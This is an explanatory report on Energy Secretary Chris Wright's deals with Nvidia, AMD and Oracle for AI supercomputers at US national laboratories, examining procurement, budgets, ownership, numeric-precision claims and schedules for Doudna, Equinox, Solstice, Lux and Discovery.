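# Chris Wright's partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and AI companies at the US national laboratories

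## Chris Wright's aims and the laboratories' role in AI

In 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced several agreements to place new AI supercomputers in the Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories and to bring in models from leading AI companies. The partners include the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the computer companies Dell and Oracle, and model developers such as OpenAI. From October 2025 Wright promoted what he called a different kind of partnership, in which companies share the cost and use of a machine.

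Wright took office in February 2025 after a career in the energy industry, most recently as head of Liberty Energy, an oil and gas services company. His department is responsible for energy policy and the country's nuclear weapons complex, and it is one of the world's largest owners of scientific computers.

### The laboratories and their computers

DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors such as universities and non-profit companies run most of them. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore work on nuclear weapons. Others, including Argonne near Chicago and Lawrence Berkeley in California, do mainly open research in fields such as physics, materials and biology. DOE's Office of Science funds much of that research. According to Berkeley Lab, the office supports more basic research in the physical sciences than any other body in the United States.

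The laboratories need supercomputers because they study many things that are hard to test. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and weapons scientists have since relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Fusion researchers model how hot plasma behaves long before anyone builds the reactor. NERSC, the computing centre at Berkeley Lab, began as a service for fusion research and now supports more than 11,000 scientists. AI has added another use for the same hardware. A model trained on experimental data or past simulations can replace a slow calculation or help researchers decide what to try next.

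Modern supercomputers get most of their speed from GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and are also used to train and run AI models. A petaflop is a speed of a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a million trillion per second. In 2022, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to pass one exaflop on the standard test.

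Such figures mean little unless the precision of the numbers is stated. The FP64 format stores a number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. FP8 uses 8 bits, and FP4 uses 4, which allows only 16 possible values. A chip processes short numbers much faster than long ones, so its FP4 speed can be hundreds of times its FP64 speed. Many simulations need FP64 because they advance through a vast number of small steps and a rounding error in one step carries into the next, while AI models are far less sensitive to rounding.

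NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* describes a public discussion with Wright in May 2026, in which Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, put Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, at 5,000 exaflops. He called this "five times larger than the entire TOP500 supercomputer list combined". The comparison is misleading because the TOP500 ranks machines on an FP64 test, and Buck's figures must refer to a less precise number format, which Nvidia did not specify. His ratio would give the 500 machines about 1,000 exaflops in total, or two each on average, yet in late 2025 only four had passed even one exaflop on that test. Solstice will have nothing like a fivefold lead for simulations in FP64.

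DOE usually buys its large machines by competitive procurement. Laboratory staff set out what they need, including scientific programs the computer must run well. Vendors submit designs and prices, reviewers compare the bids, and the government pays the winner, subject to tests on the finished machine. For Frontier, DOE invited bids in April 2018 and announced the contract in May 2019. The machine passed an exaflop three years later and opened to general users in 2023. Much of those five years went to engineering because the winning bid relied on chips that did not yet exist, so a quicker contract would not have removed that part of the wait.

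Wright regards the procurement process itself as an obstacle. Under the new partnerships "we don't go through a long process", he said on 7 May 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Instead, the two sides agree "a business deal that works for industry and government". He added that the government "is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them. Private vendors also designed and built Frontier, so this part is less of a change than it sounds. The larger changes are in who pays, who gets time on the machine, and whether rival vendors can bid. Open bidding gives DOE competing prices and gives outsiders published requirements against which to judge the award. A negotiated deal may save time partly by omitting those prices and requirements.

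### Wright's stated aims

Wright's most consistently stated aim is to win an international race in AI. At Los Alamos on 24 February 2025, three weeks into the job, he called AI "the next Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. "It's equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI," he said there, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. At Berkeley Lab on 29 May 2025, he announced Doudna, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. He called AI "the Manhattan Project of our time" and said the machine would give American scientists what they needed "to win the global race for AI dominance".

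Wright thinks winning in AI would bring national security benefits, among others. At Los Alamos he said AI would change defence, economics and science. Grover (2025), reporting on Wright's stop in Albuquerque the next day, wrote that he expected AI to change how weapons are developed. Wright (2026) made much the same argument more than a year later, in written testimony to the House Science Committee in June, linking national security and long-term economic strength to the claim that "America must lead in AI".

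Wright described energy both as something AI needs and as something AI might help to produce. At Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025, he said the United States would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance", according to the official statement quoted in Rigzone's *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan*. He explained why in the May 2026 discussion with Buck. American oil output had tripled in 20 years and gas output had doubled, he said, but production of electricity, which data centres need, had barely grown. Power plants must go through studies before they can connect to the grid, and he also expected AI to cut the time these take from years to weeks or hours.

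Wright has made a more testable promise about scientific discovery. Asked in the same discussion what success would look like after 12 months, he named fusion, materials and grid connections, and promised results that the laboratories could not have achieved before. He gave no figures, and anyone checking the promise would still have to decide what counts as a result and whether it was due to the new machines.

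### The Manhattan Project comparison

Wright compares AI to the Manhattan Project mainly to argue that AI will matter as much as the bomb did and that the country that has it first will benefit most. According to the public radio station WPLN, he said at Oak Ridge that it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". Parts of the analogy hold up well. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge both began as Manhattan Project sites. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge used enormous amounts of electricity, so Wright's emphasis on power supply has a precedent there. Both technologies also moved from laboratory science to military importance within a few years.

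The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits much less well on who did the work. The project was a secret federal programme. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for it, but the government paid, owned the sites and kept the product. The leading AI companies raise their own capital, sell their models to the public, and would carry on without DOE. Wright has said that the government will not design or build the biggest machines, which is close to the reverse of the wartime arrangement.

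In the statements above, Wright also never names an AI capability that would end the race. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, a working bomb, and a test in July 1945 showed that it had succeeded. The project's history also complicates the idea of winning a race. American leaders began it for fear of a German bomb, but Allied investigators had established by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one, and the American monopoly lasted only until the first Soviet test in 1949. In Albuquerque, Grover reported, Wright instead praised the project for shortening the war and saving American lives. The left-wing site Daily Kos, in *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*, called his comparison "atomically out of touch" and pointed out that the nuclear arms race is itself highly controversial. The piece is partisan and mocking, but it identifies a real omission. In June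 1945, some of the project's own scientists warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would set off an arms race.

In his statements at these events, Wright did not mention accidents with AI, its misuse or a loss of human control over it. The danger he named at Los Alamos was that of coming second. In May 2026 he responded to public worries about electricity prices and about AI replacing people. He argued that building data centres and power plants would bring costs down, and said that AI "supercharges humans" and "does not replace you". Several weeks later he told an industry audience that there was "nothing wrong" with critics of data centres and that he hoped to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs, 2026, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*).

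The laboratories do study AI risks, although Wright left the subject out when he explained why they should have more AI. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of "incorrect, unverifiable, and potentially harmful outputs" and describes work to test AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for cyber threats to the power grid. The page dates from November 2024, before Wright took office, and staff last revised it in May 2026.

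### Supporters, and the dispute over the science budget

Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann, both Tennessee Republicans, joined Wright at Oak Ridge in February 2025, along with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman stressed the country's need for energy, according to the local business site Teknovation.biz. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Doudna "a time machine for science" at the Berkeley announcement. Huang and Brockman both lead companies that stood to gain from the policy, so their praise is weak evidence for it.

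Jonathan Bagger, the chief executive of the American Physical Society, quoted Wright's line about the next Manhattan Project to House appropriators, the members who write spending bills. He used it in *APS testimony to the U.S. House Appropriations Subcommittee on Energy and Water* (2025) to support a request for at least $9.5 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The administration requested $7.09 billion, a cut of 14%, and almost the same amount the next year.

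| Fiscal year | Level the year before | Administration's request | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $8.24 billion | $7.09 billion | About $8.25 billion, or $8.4 billion with repurposed funds |
| 2027 | About $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | House bill: $8.53 billion; no final law by late November 2026 |

Wright defended the first of these requests while hinting that he disliked it. On 7 May 2025 he told House appropriators that he supported the cut and that the laboratories could "do more with less" (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Secretary Defends Proposed Budget Cuts, Denies Freezing Funds*). Fleischmann, his ally at Oak Ridge, replied that he hoped to "see some type of increase there" (Roll Call, 2025). By June Wright's tone had softened. He told senators that he was "very open" to a larger laboratory budget (Zhang, 2025, *DOE Secretary Defends Cuts to National Labs while Suggesting Future Boost*),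 and FedScoop quoted him as "keen, actually, to grow the budget" for AI work. When Senator Alex Padilla of California pressed him, Wright said, "It does hurt me to cut spending in science", and Padilla interrupted to tell him not to do it.

A DOE spokesperson then told the news site NOTUS that Wright strongly supported the request. The spokesperson said Wright's comments about more money for the laboratories referred to AI funding in a separate tax and spending law and to public-private partnerships. This explanation suggests that he expected the laboratories' AI work to grow through deals with companies and one-off funds while their regular research budget shrank.

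Wright's critics doubted that the laboratories' budgets could be cut without harming their work on AI. In July 2025 Senators Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff and Representative Zoe Lofgren, all California Democrats, demanded that the administration reverse the cuts. Laboratories were already laying off staff, and *Schiff, Padilla, Lofgren Demand Reversal of Layoffs, Budget Cuts at National Laboratories* (2025), published by Schiff's office, lists harm to AI development among the consequences. Wright often names fusion as a field that AI will speed up, but "the budget they proposed cut it," Andrew Holland, head of the Fusion Industry Association, told E&E News for *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs*. The reduction for 2026 was about $45 million.

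Congress largely sided with the critics. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the final sum for 2026 at $8.4 billion, $1.3 billion more than the administration had wanted. Other official documents list about $8.25 billion. The difference is probably money that Congress moved from the 2021 infrastructure law. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, includes that money in the higher total.

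The administration's 2027 budget proposal sharpened the contrast between machines and research. It included $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, to support three supercomputers (Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne), and a $1.1 billion cut to the Office of Science. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, traced the $1.2 billion to unspent funds for hydrogen projects, while the House Science Committee described it as science money that the administration had reallocated. Zhang's account is more specific and explains why the sum sits outside DOE's headline total. If Zhang is right, cancelling the computers would not by itself restore any research grants.

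In the Office of Science's computing division, though, DOE openly proposed merging several core research programmes in mathematics and computing to free money for high-performance computing, quantum science and AI. The division's funding would fall by only 1%, compared with 54% for biological and environmental research and 20% for basic energy sciences, which covers much of chemistry and materials. Fusion research would gain 7%, but the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion project in France, would fall by more than half.

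Wright defended the package before the House Science Committee in June 2026. In his written testimony, he presented the $1.2 billion for supercomputers and the $7.14 billion for science as parts of one effort. House appropriators instead wrote a bill that raised the Office of Science's funding to $8.53 billion and gave the Office of AI and Quantum nothing. If the final budget does the same, DOE will have to find the money for the three machines elsewhere.

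Few of the scientists' representatives objected to the computers themselves. In a letter to Wright on 21 September 2026, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and the laboratories, asked for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028. It put core research first and suggested up to $5 billion more for fields that include AI, quantum technology and fusion. In Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Irene Ngun more bluntly contrasted the administration's promise of a "Golden Age of Science" with budget requests that would shrink nearly every major civilian research account. The Genesis Mission is the federal programme to speed up research with AI. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs it, has rejected reports that his office diverts research funds to it, according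 to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Senate appropriators published their own draft for DOE on 12 November 2026. Ngun found that the Senate drafts stay close to the 2026 level for most civilian research accounts. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final version, and the temporary law funding the government ran only to 11 December.

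## The Nvidia machines at Berkeley and Argonne

Doudna, the Nvidia machine at Berkeley Lab, is an ordinary government purchase. Equinox and Solstice, the Nvidia machines at Argonne, are part of Wright's partnership model, and DOE gave far less detail about their funding and access when it announced them.

### Doudna

Wright announced the Doudna supercomputer at Berkeley Lab on 29 May 2025, alongside Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Paul Perez, a senior vice president at Dell. The machine is named after Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at the laboratory who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for her work on gene editing and who also spoke at the event. Wright said the computer would "advance scientific discovery from chemistry to physics to biology", according to NVIDIA's *The Supercomputer Designed to Accelerate Nobel-Worthy Science*. Huang called the machine a foundation for the country's economic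 leadership and, with that, its national security, in remarks that Reuters reported and Berkeley Lab reprinted.

Dell holds the contract for Doudna and supplies its liquid-cooled servers. They will contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which pair a general-purpose processor, Vera, with a GPU, Rubin. "We're not just building a faster computer," said Nick Wright, the machine's chief architect, in insideHPC's *DOE Announces ‘Doudna’ Dell-NVIDIA Supercomputer at NERSC* (2025). DOE's experimental sites will also send Doudna live measurements over ESnet, the department's research network, for analysis in near real time. A scientist who learns quickly that a sample is out of place can fix it before the session on the instrument ends. These analyses cannot wait for a long simulation to finish, so Doudna will have one storage system built for speed and another meant to give urgent jobs a dependable flow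 of data.

Berkeley Lab promised more than ten times the performance of Perlmutter, NERSC's current flagship. Business Insider, in a passage that Berkeley Lab reprinted, described this as ten times the "scientific output" for two to three times the power. By those figures, the new machine would produce between three and five times as much output per unit of electricity. "Output" presumably means finished work on a chosen set of scientific programs, and the gain for any one program could be well above or below ten times.

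NERSC has plenty of demand to fill the machine. About half of its 11,000 users work at universities and about a third at DOE laboratories, according to *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request. Each year they ask for three to ten times more computing time than NERSC can give, and they compete for it with proposals that scientists judge on merit.

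According to the same budget chapter, DOE funds Doudna through an Office of Science budget line that would rise from $170 million to $183 million in 2027. That line also covers the running of Perlmutter and a planned data centre, so it does not show Doudna's cost alone. But the project has passed the review at which DOE fixes a large project's cost, scope and schedule, and Congress can hold the department to those figures.

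In January 2026 NERSC received Cech, a small early-access system with 72 CPUs and 144 GPUs from Blackwell, the chip generation before Rubin. Staff from NERSC and Dell are using it to practice assembly and installation and to test Doudna's software. Outside researchers had no immediate access. In its March account of Cech, Berkeley Lab said it expected Doudna in "late 2026", still within the year originally promised.

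Berkeley Lab did not appear to have announced Doudna's arrival by early December, with less than four weeks of 2026 left. Even if Doudna arrived on time, researchers would not be able to use it that year, because large supercomputers need months of testing, as Frontier did. A delay would do limited harm, because DOE's 2027 budget request also includes money to run Perlmutter at full capacity.

### Equinox and Solstice

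The Argonne announcement came on 28 October 2025, during an Nvidia conference in Washington. Argonne would start at once to build Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. Solstice would follow with 100,000 and become the largest AI supercomputer in DOE's laboratories. Oracle would "immediately" give DOE researchers access to Nvidia GPUs through its cloud, so they could begin work before either machine was ready.

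Wright called the deal "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The department said its new model involved "shared investments and shared computing power" and would bring machines online faster. Researchers are to use the two systems to train large AI models for open science and to connect them to instruments such as the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility. The same day, Argonne announced three smaller Nvidia systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara, which belong to separate arrangements. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes them as mainly for running trained models and for teaching.

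The DOE announcement promised Equinox in 2026, and NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of the year. In May 2026, Nvidia said that Equinox was "being stood up now". Neither Argonne nor Nvidia seems to have announced since then that researchers are using it. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on 20 November that Lux, at Oak Ridge, was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which indirectly suggests that researchers were not yet using Equinox. Equinox has therefore probably missed Nvidia's date by at least five months, although parts of it may already be working.

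Solstice never had a public target date, but its design has changed. The October 2025 plan specified Blackwell GPUs, and by May 2026 Nvidia was describing a machine with 100,000 GPUs of the newer Vera Rubin generation. Such a switch is easy only before the hardware is installed, so Solstice was probably still at an early stage that spring.

### Who pays, who owns and who may use the Argonne machines

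DOE gave no cost for the project when it announced the deal and did not respond to a request for comment, according to *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025). The DOE and Nvidia announcements also left out who would own the machines and how the partners would divide the computing time.

The largest related federal sum is the $1.2 billion that DOE requested for its Office of AI and Quantum for 2027, but House appropriators declined to fund the request. Zhang reported that the money would pay for running Lux, Equinox and Solstice, related upgrades to laboratory buildings and power, and work on quantum computing. DOE's *Crosscuts*, another part of the request, likewise refers to "facility operations and infrastructure", and neither description mentions buying the computers.

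The sum would not be enough to buy the machines either. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, the 110,000 GPUs in the original plan would cost $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion, before buildings, networks or electricity. Large buyers may get discounts, but hardly enough to close the gap. Either the companies are putting up most of the capital, or DOE will pay them back over time, for example through fees for computing. In the second case, taxpayers could still end up covering most of the cost. The phrase "shared investments" could describe either arrangement.

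Ownership of the machines is just as unclear. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of Department of Energy (DOE) slides from March 2026, lists Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud division, and Doudna under NERSC with no partner. Oracle sells a service in which it installs and runs its own cloud equipment inside a customer's building. If the Argonne machines work that way, Oracle would own them and DOE would be a customer with a reserved share. DOE did not say so in its announcement.

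DOE promised that scientists "from Argonne and across the country" would benefit, and Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, spoke of preparing thousands of researchers. Ian Buck of Nvidia went further in May 2026, saying the technology was "for all of world science to go get access to". But Nvidia had also written that Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases", which must mean companies will run some of their own work on it. If they used half the machine's time, public researchers would have the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, far more than they have now but less than the headlines promised. The partners would also have to decide whose work runs first when the machine is full and whether companies must publish anything in return for using it.

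DOE still buys machines through ordinary purchasing. Its 2027 budget request continues to fund Doudna and the next large machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne as regular Office of Science projects. So far the partnerships add to ordinary purchasing, and Argonne will have machines of both kinds to compare.

### From 2,200 exaflops to 5,000

In October 2025 Nvidia credited the two Argonne machines together with 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". Seven months later Buck gave a figure of 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone. Nvidia did not state the numerical precision in either case, but it is fairly easy to work out by dividing each total by the number of GPUs. It helps that Berkeley Lab published Cech's speed in two formats.

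| System and date of figure | Speed | GPUs | Speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cech, March 2026, FP64 | 5.76 petaflops | 144 Blackwell | 0.04 petaflops |
| Cech, March 2026, FP4 | 1.44 exaflops | 144 Blackwell | 10 petaflops |
| Equinox and Solstice, October 2025 | 2,200 exaflops | 110,000 Blackwell | 20 petaflops |
| Solstice, May 2026 | 5,000 exaflops | 100,000 Rubin | 50 petaflops |

The October figure is exactly twice Cech's FP4 speed per chip. The doubling almost certainly comes from a feature called sparsity. When two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time, and Nvidia often advertises the faster rate. Many real models do not have zeros in this pattern. The May figure matches the 50 petaflops in FP4 that Nvidia advertises for running a trained model on a Rubin GPU, compared with 35 petaflops for training one.

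Both totals are therefore FP4 figures, and the change of chip explains the difference between them. Solstice accounted for 2,000 of the original 2,200 exaflops, so its figure rose two and a half times with the same number of GPUs. The real improvement will depend on the workload, because the two figures are based on different assumptions about how well the chips can be used.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned in 2025 that the Argonne numbers were "almost certainly" FP4 or FP8. It expected Solstice to beat El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, at AI work, but said the two machines' published speeds were not comparable. El Capitan led the TOP500 in late 2025 with about 1.8 exaflops, measured by solving a huge set of equations in FP64. Nvidia's totals are theoretical maximums, calculated by multiplying the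 rated speed of one chip by the number of chips.

A fairer comparison uses FP64 performance. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 33 trillion FP64 calculations per second, which gives Solstice a theoretical maximum of 3.3 exaflops. El Capitan and Frontier each reached about two thirds of their maximum in the TOP500 test. If Solstice did the same, it would score a little over 2 exaflops, which might put it near the top of the list but only slightly ahead of El Capitan.

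### Can AI chips still do simulation?

The switch to Rubin made Solstice much faster for AI and somewhat slower for traditional simulation. A Blackwell GPU performs 40 trillion FP64 calculations per second, so the original Solstice would have had a maximum of 4 FP64 exaflops. Each new generation of chips devotes more of its area to the short number formats that AI companies want, because those companies buy far more chips than laboratories do. A laboratory that mainly runs simulations therefore pays for circuits it can barely use, which worries many people whose simulations depend on FP64.

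The loss matters less than the ratio suggests because NERSC's old machines were much slower. Sudip Dosanjh, the centre's director, said that one cabinet of Cech's chips has twice the FP64 capability of Edison, the flagship that filled the whole computer room until 2019. Many simulations also spend more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic, so faster memory helps them more than extra FP64 circuits would. Galen Shipman, a chief architect at Los Alamos, credited work on "unmet needs – like high-memory bandwidth" for large gains on the laboratory's hardest problems, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs DOE's weapons programmes.

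Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, sees the two kinds of work merging. When Argonne announced its machines, he said scientists can combine AI models with large calculations and use the results to guide experiments as they happen. This is a good reason to want both kinds of computing in one place, but scientists still need FP64 because a model trained on simulations can copy their errors. Dosanjh, Shipman and Stevens all work for laboratories that are receiving Nvidia hardware.

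One of Nvidia's two answers is software that imitates FP64. It cuts each long number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the chip's fast AI circuits and adds up the results. Nvidia says this can raise a Rubin GPU to about 200 trillion FP64 calculations per second, six times its ordinary rate. The method suits programs that multiply large tables with few zeros, but it does much less for the many simulations in which most entries are zero or memory is the bottleneck.

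The other answer is a new chip, Rubin HPC, which Nvidia presented at a supercomputing conference in Chicago on 16 November 2026. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, against about 28,000 in the standard Rubin, according to *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026). Buck argued that AI agents working on science will themselves need faster simulations to test their ideas. His argument is sensible, but it also supports part of the critics' case, because Nvidia would have little reason to design such a chip if the standard one served simulation equally well. However, the chip's FP64 speed can't be worked out from its core count, and Nvidia doesn't plan to ship it until 2028. That is too late for Doudna, and also for Solstice unless its schedule is very slow.

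### Los Alamos and the $1 billion pledge

Los Alamos is getting two Vera Rubin machines, Mission and Vision, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Mission will simulate nuclear weapons and should be four times faster than Crossroads, the laboratory's current system for that work, according to ExecutiveGov. Vision will support AI research in national security, energy and other sciences. NNSA expected a first test server in the summer of 2026 and full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said the machines would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes", but did not give an example of a task they would speed up that much.

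In October 2026 Huang promised that Nvidia would spend $1 billion over five years on American science, including quantum computing and the national laboratories. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, noted that the company had not itemised the sum. Spread evenly, it comes to $200 million a year, or about 2.4% of what Congress gave the Office of Science in 2026. Its value to the laboratories will depend heavily on how much of it is money they can spend freely. Nvidia could meet part of the pledge with its own chips, counted at list price, which is much more than they cost to make.

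## The AMD machines at Oak Ridge

On 27 October 2025, the day before the Argonne announcement, Wright presented the first deal under his partnership model, which would give Oak Ridge National Laboratory two supercomputers with AMD chips. Lux, a fairly small machine for AI, would start running within months, and Discovery, the successor to Frontier, would follow in 2028. DOE put the cost of the two machines at more than $1 billion in public and private money.

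### Two deals in one announcement

Only Lux clearly belongs to the new partnership model. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), Wright called Lux "the first example of a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" and said that Discovery came from "a competitive procurement process", in which vendors bid and the government pays for the machine.

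Press coverage soon blurred the difference. Reuters reported a single $1 billion partnership, in a story preserved in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*. A DOE official told Reuters that the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This doesn't match what DOE had announced about Discovery. It also oversimplifies the arrangement for Lux. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the laboratory's computing centre, describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE", so DOE must be paying for part of that machine too.

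DOE did not say how the $1 billion was split between the two computers, but Lux probably accounts for a small part of it. Even at the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once quoted for a Blackwell chip, Lux's just over 4,000 GPUs would cost $120 million to $160 million, before processors, networks and installation. Frontier's contract was worth more than $600 million, and Discovery is meant to be far more powerful. Most of the $1 billion is therefore probably for Discovery, which is an ordinary government purchase.

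| | Lux | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| How DOE obtained it | Partnership with AMD | Competitive procurement |
| GPU | AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X |
| Promised date | "Early 2026" | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Running | In preparation |

### How AMD and DOE share Lux

Oak Ridge operates Lux for DOE, as it does Frontier, and allocates 3.5 million node-hours a year. Each node is a server with eight GPUs, and 400 nodes running nonstop for a year would provide 3.5 million node-hours. Lux has slightly more than 500 nodes, so about a fifth of its theoretical capacity is left for maintenance, breakdowns and other services.

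Half of the quota, equivalent to about 200 nodes or 1,600 GPUs in constant use, goes to the Genesis Mission. Oak Ridge reserves the other half for paid work. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its own products. It will offer some to public or private partners and help them tune their programs for its chips.

Scientists who publish their findings can generally use DOE's research facilities for free, while those who want to keep their findings private pay the full cost. Oak Ridge charges this full-cost rate for the paid half of Lux, but lists no price on its public page. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who once worked at NERSC, understands that AMD will buy its time "on some sort of cost recovery basis". If so, DOE would cover its expenses and make no profit. If AMD also has to pay for each hour it uses, it is still unclear what its investment bought. AMD may have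 supplied the hardware cheaply, or its investment may count towards later bills.

The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. A customer could use that up in about 18 days on 400 nodes, or keep 40 nodes busy for the full six months. Each such purchase takes a fifth of the paid half for that period, so Lux has room for at most five of these customers at a time, and fewer once AMD has taken its share. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, a common commercial price in 2025, each would pay $2.8 million to $4.2 million. DOE's rate may be different, but the minimum alone will keep out small companies and most university groups.

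Oak Ridge says no other system offers GPUs on this scale without a long-term commitment. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. Customers who also have time on Frontier can run simulations there, save the output to storage shared with Lux, and use Lux to train AI models on that output. The security rules allow export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add protected health records and some military technology.

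### A late start and a normal score

DOE promised Lux for "early 2026", and Reuters reported that it would come online within six months, or by late April. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gave only "in 2026". In a later post, AMD said Lux was still under construction and that it expected funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November, and Amir reported four days later that it was live. It was roughly half a year later than DOE had promised, but still within the laboratory's 2026 date.

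Lux was still quick by the standards of government supercomputers. It appeared on the TOP500 less than 13 months after the announcement, compared with three years for Frontier. Before Lux was built, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters that she had never seen a faster deployment of a computer this size. The comparison with Frontier overstates the partnership model's speed advantage, because AMD had launched the MI355X in June 2025 and Lux did not have to wait for new chips. Skipping the bidding stage may have saved about 13 months, the time it took for Frontier, or less, since a small order of existing chips needs a simpler competition.

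Lux reached 220.79 petaflops in the FP64 test, about 70% of its theoretical maximum of 317. That percentage is normal and slightly higher than Frontier's or El Capitan's, though LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the June list from TOP500 (2026), reached 80%. Lux's measured speed is about a sixth of Frontier's.

Oak Ridge lists Lux's AI performance as 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 40 with 4-bit numbers (FP4). The laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, said it would have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. He was probably comparing Lux's FP4 figure with the roughly 14 exaflops that Frontier can reach with 16-bit numbers, the shortest floating-point format its chips handle. With 16-bit numbers, Lux would be slower than Frontier, at about 10 exaflops. The threefold gain would therefore be limited to models that work well with 4-bit numbers, and other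 models would gain much less or nothing.

Lux gives up less simulation speed than the Argonne machines do. Each of its GPUs can perform 78 trillion FP64 calculations per second, about twice as many as Nvidia's Blackwell and more than twice as many as Rubin.

In October 2025 AMD (2025) named Oracle's cloud division among the developers of Lux, and Oak Ridge said the system would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle were "quietly dropped around early 2026". By November, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Lux SI+HPC Supercomputer Debuts in the Top500, Advances Genesis Mission Goals* (2026) credited only the laboratory, AMD and the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). None of them appears to have explained the omission. The change matters beyond Oak Ridge because Oracle is also a partner in Equinox and Solstice.

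The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Discovery

HPE will build Discovery with AMD's MI430X, a version of AMD's next GPU adapted for scientific computing. Oak Ridge wants the machine for simulation and AI, and names safer and cheaper nuclear power, computer models of individual patients and faster aircraft design among its uses. DOE promised performance "far exceeding Frontier". Streiffer also expected enormous gains, but told Reuters he could not predict how large they would be.

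AMD says Discovery will have "full native FP64 precision". Its chips will do FP64 arithmetic in hardware, without relying on the software emulation that Nvidia offers for Rubin. This should suit researchers whose simulations benefit little from AI hardware.

The schedule does not seem to have changed. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* still gave 2028 for delivery when Lux was under construction. A university team had begun helping to prepare the machine by July, according to UDaily's *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer to its limits* (2026). Such work starts early because scientists must adapt their programs to a new chip before they can use it well.

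### Wright's forecasts on fusion and cancer

Speaking to Reuters about the machines, Wright said that computation from these AI systems would lead to "practical pathways to harness fusion energy in the next two or three years", or between late 2027 and late 2028. He also said he hoped that most cancers would become "manageable conditions" in "the next five or eight years", or between late 2030 and late 2033.

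Discovery can't help with the fusion forecast because it will open to users in 2029, after the forecast period has ended. Lux started only in November 2026, which leaves between one and two years to use it before the period ends.

AI can help with the problem Wright described to Reuters, the instability of hot plasma. In 2024 a Princeton-led team reported an AI controller that predicted one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to steer the plasma away from it. But a power plant also needs walls that survive years of neutron damage and a way to breed tritium, a scarce fuel. Simulation can narrow the choice of materials for both, but someone still has to build and test them. Scientists already use Frontier for tritium research.

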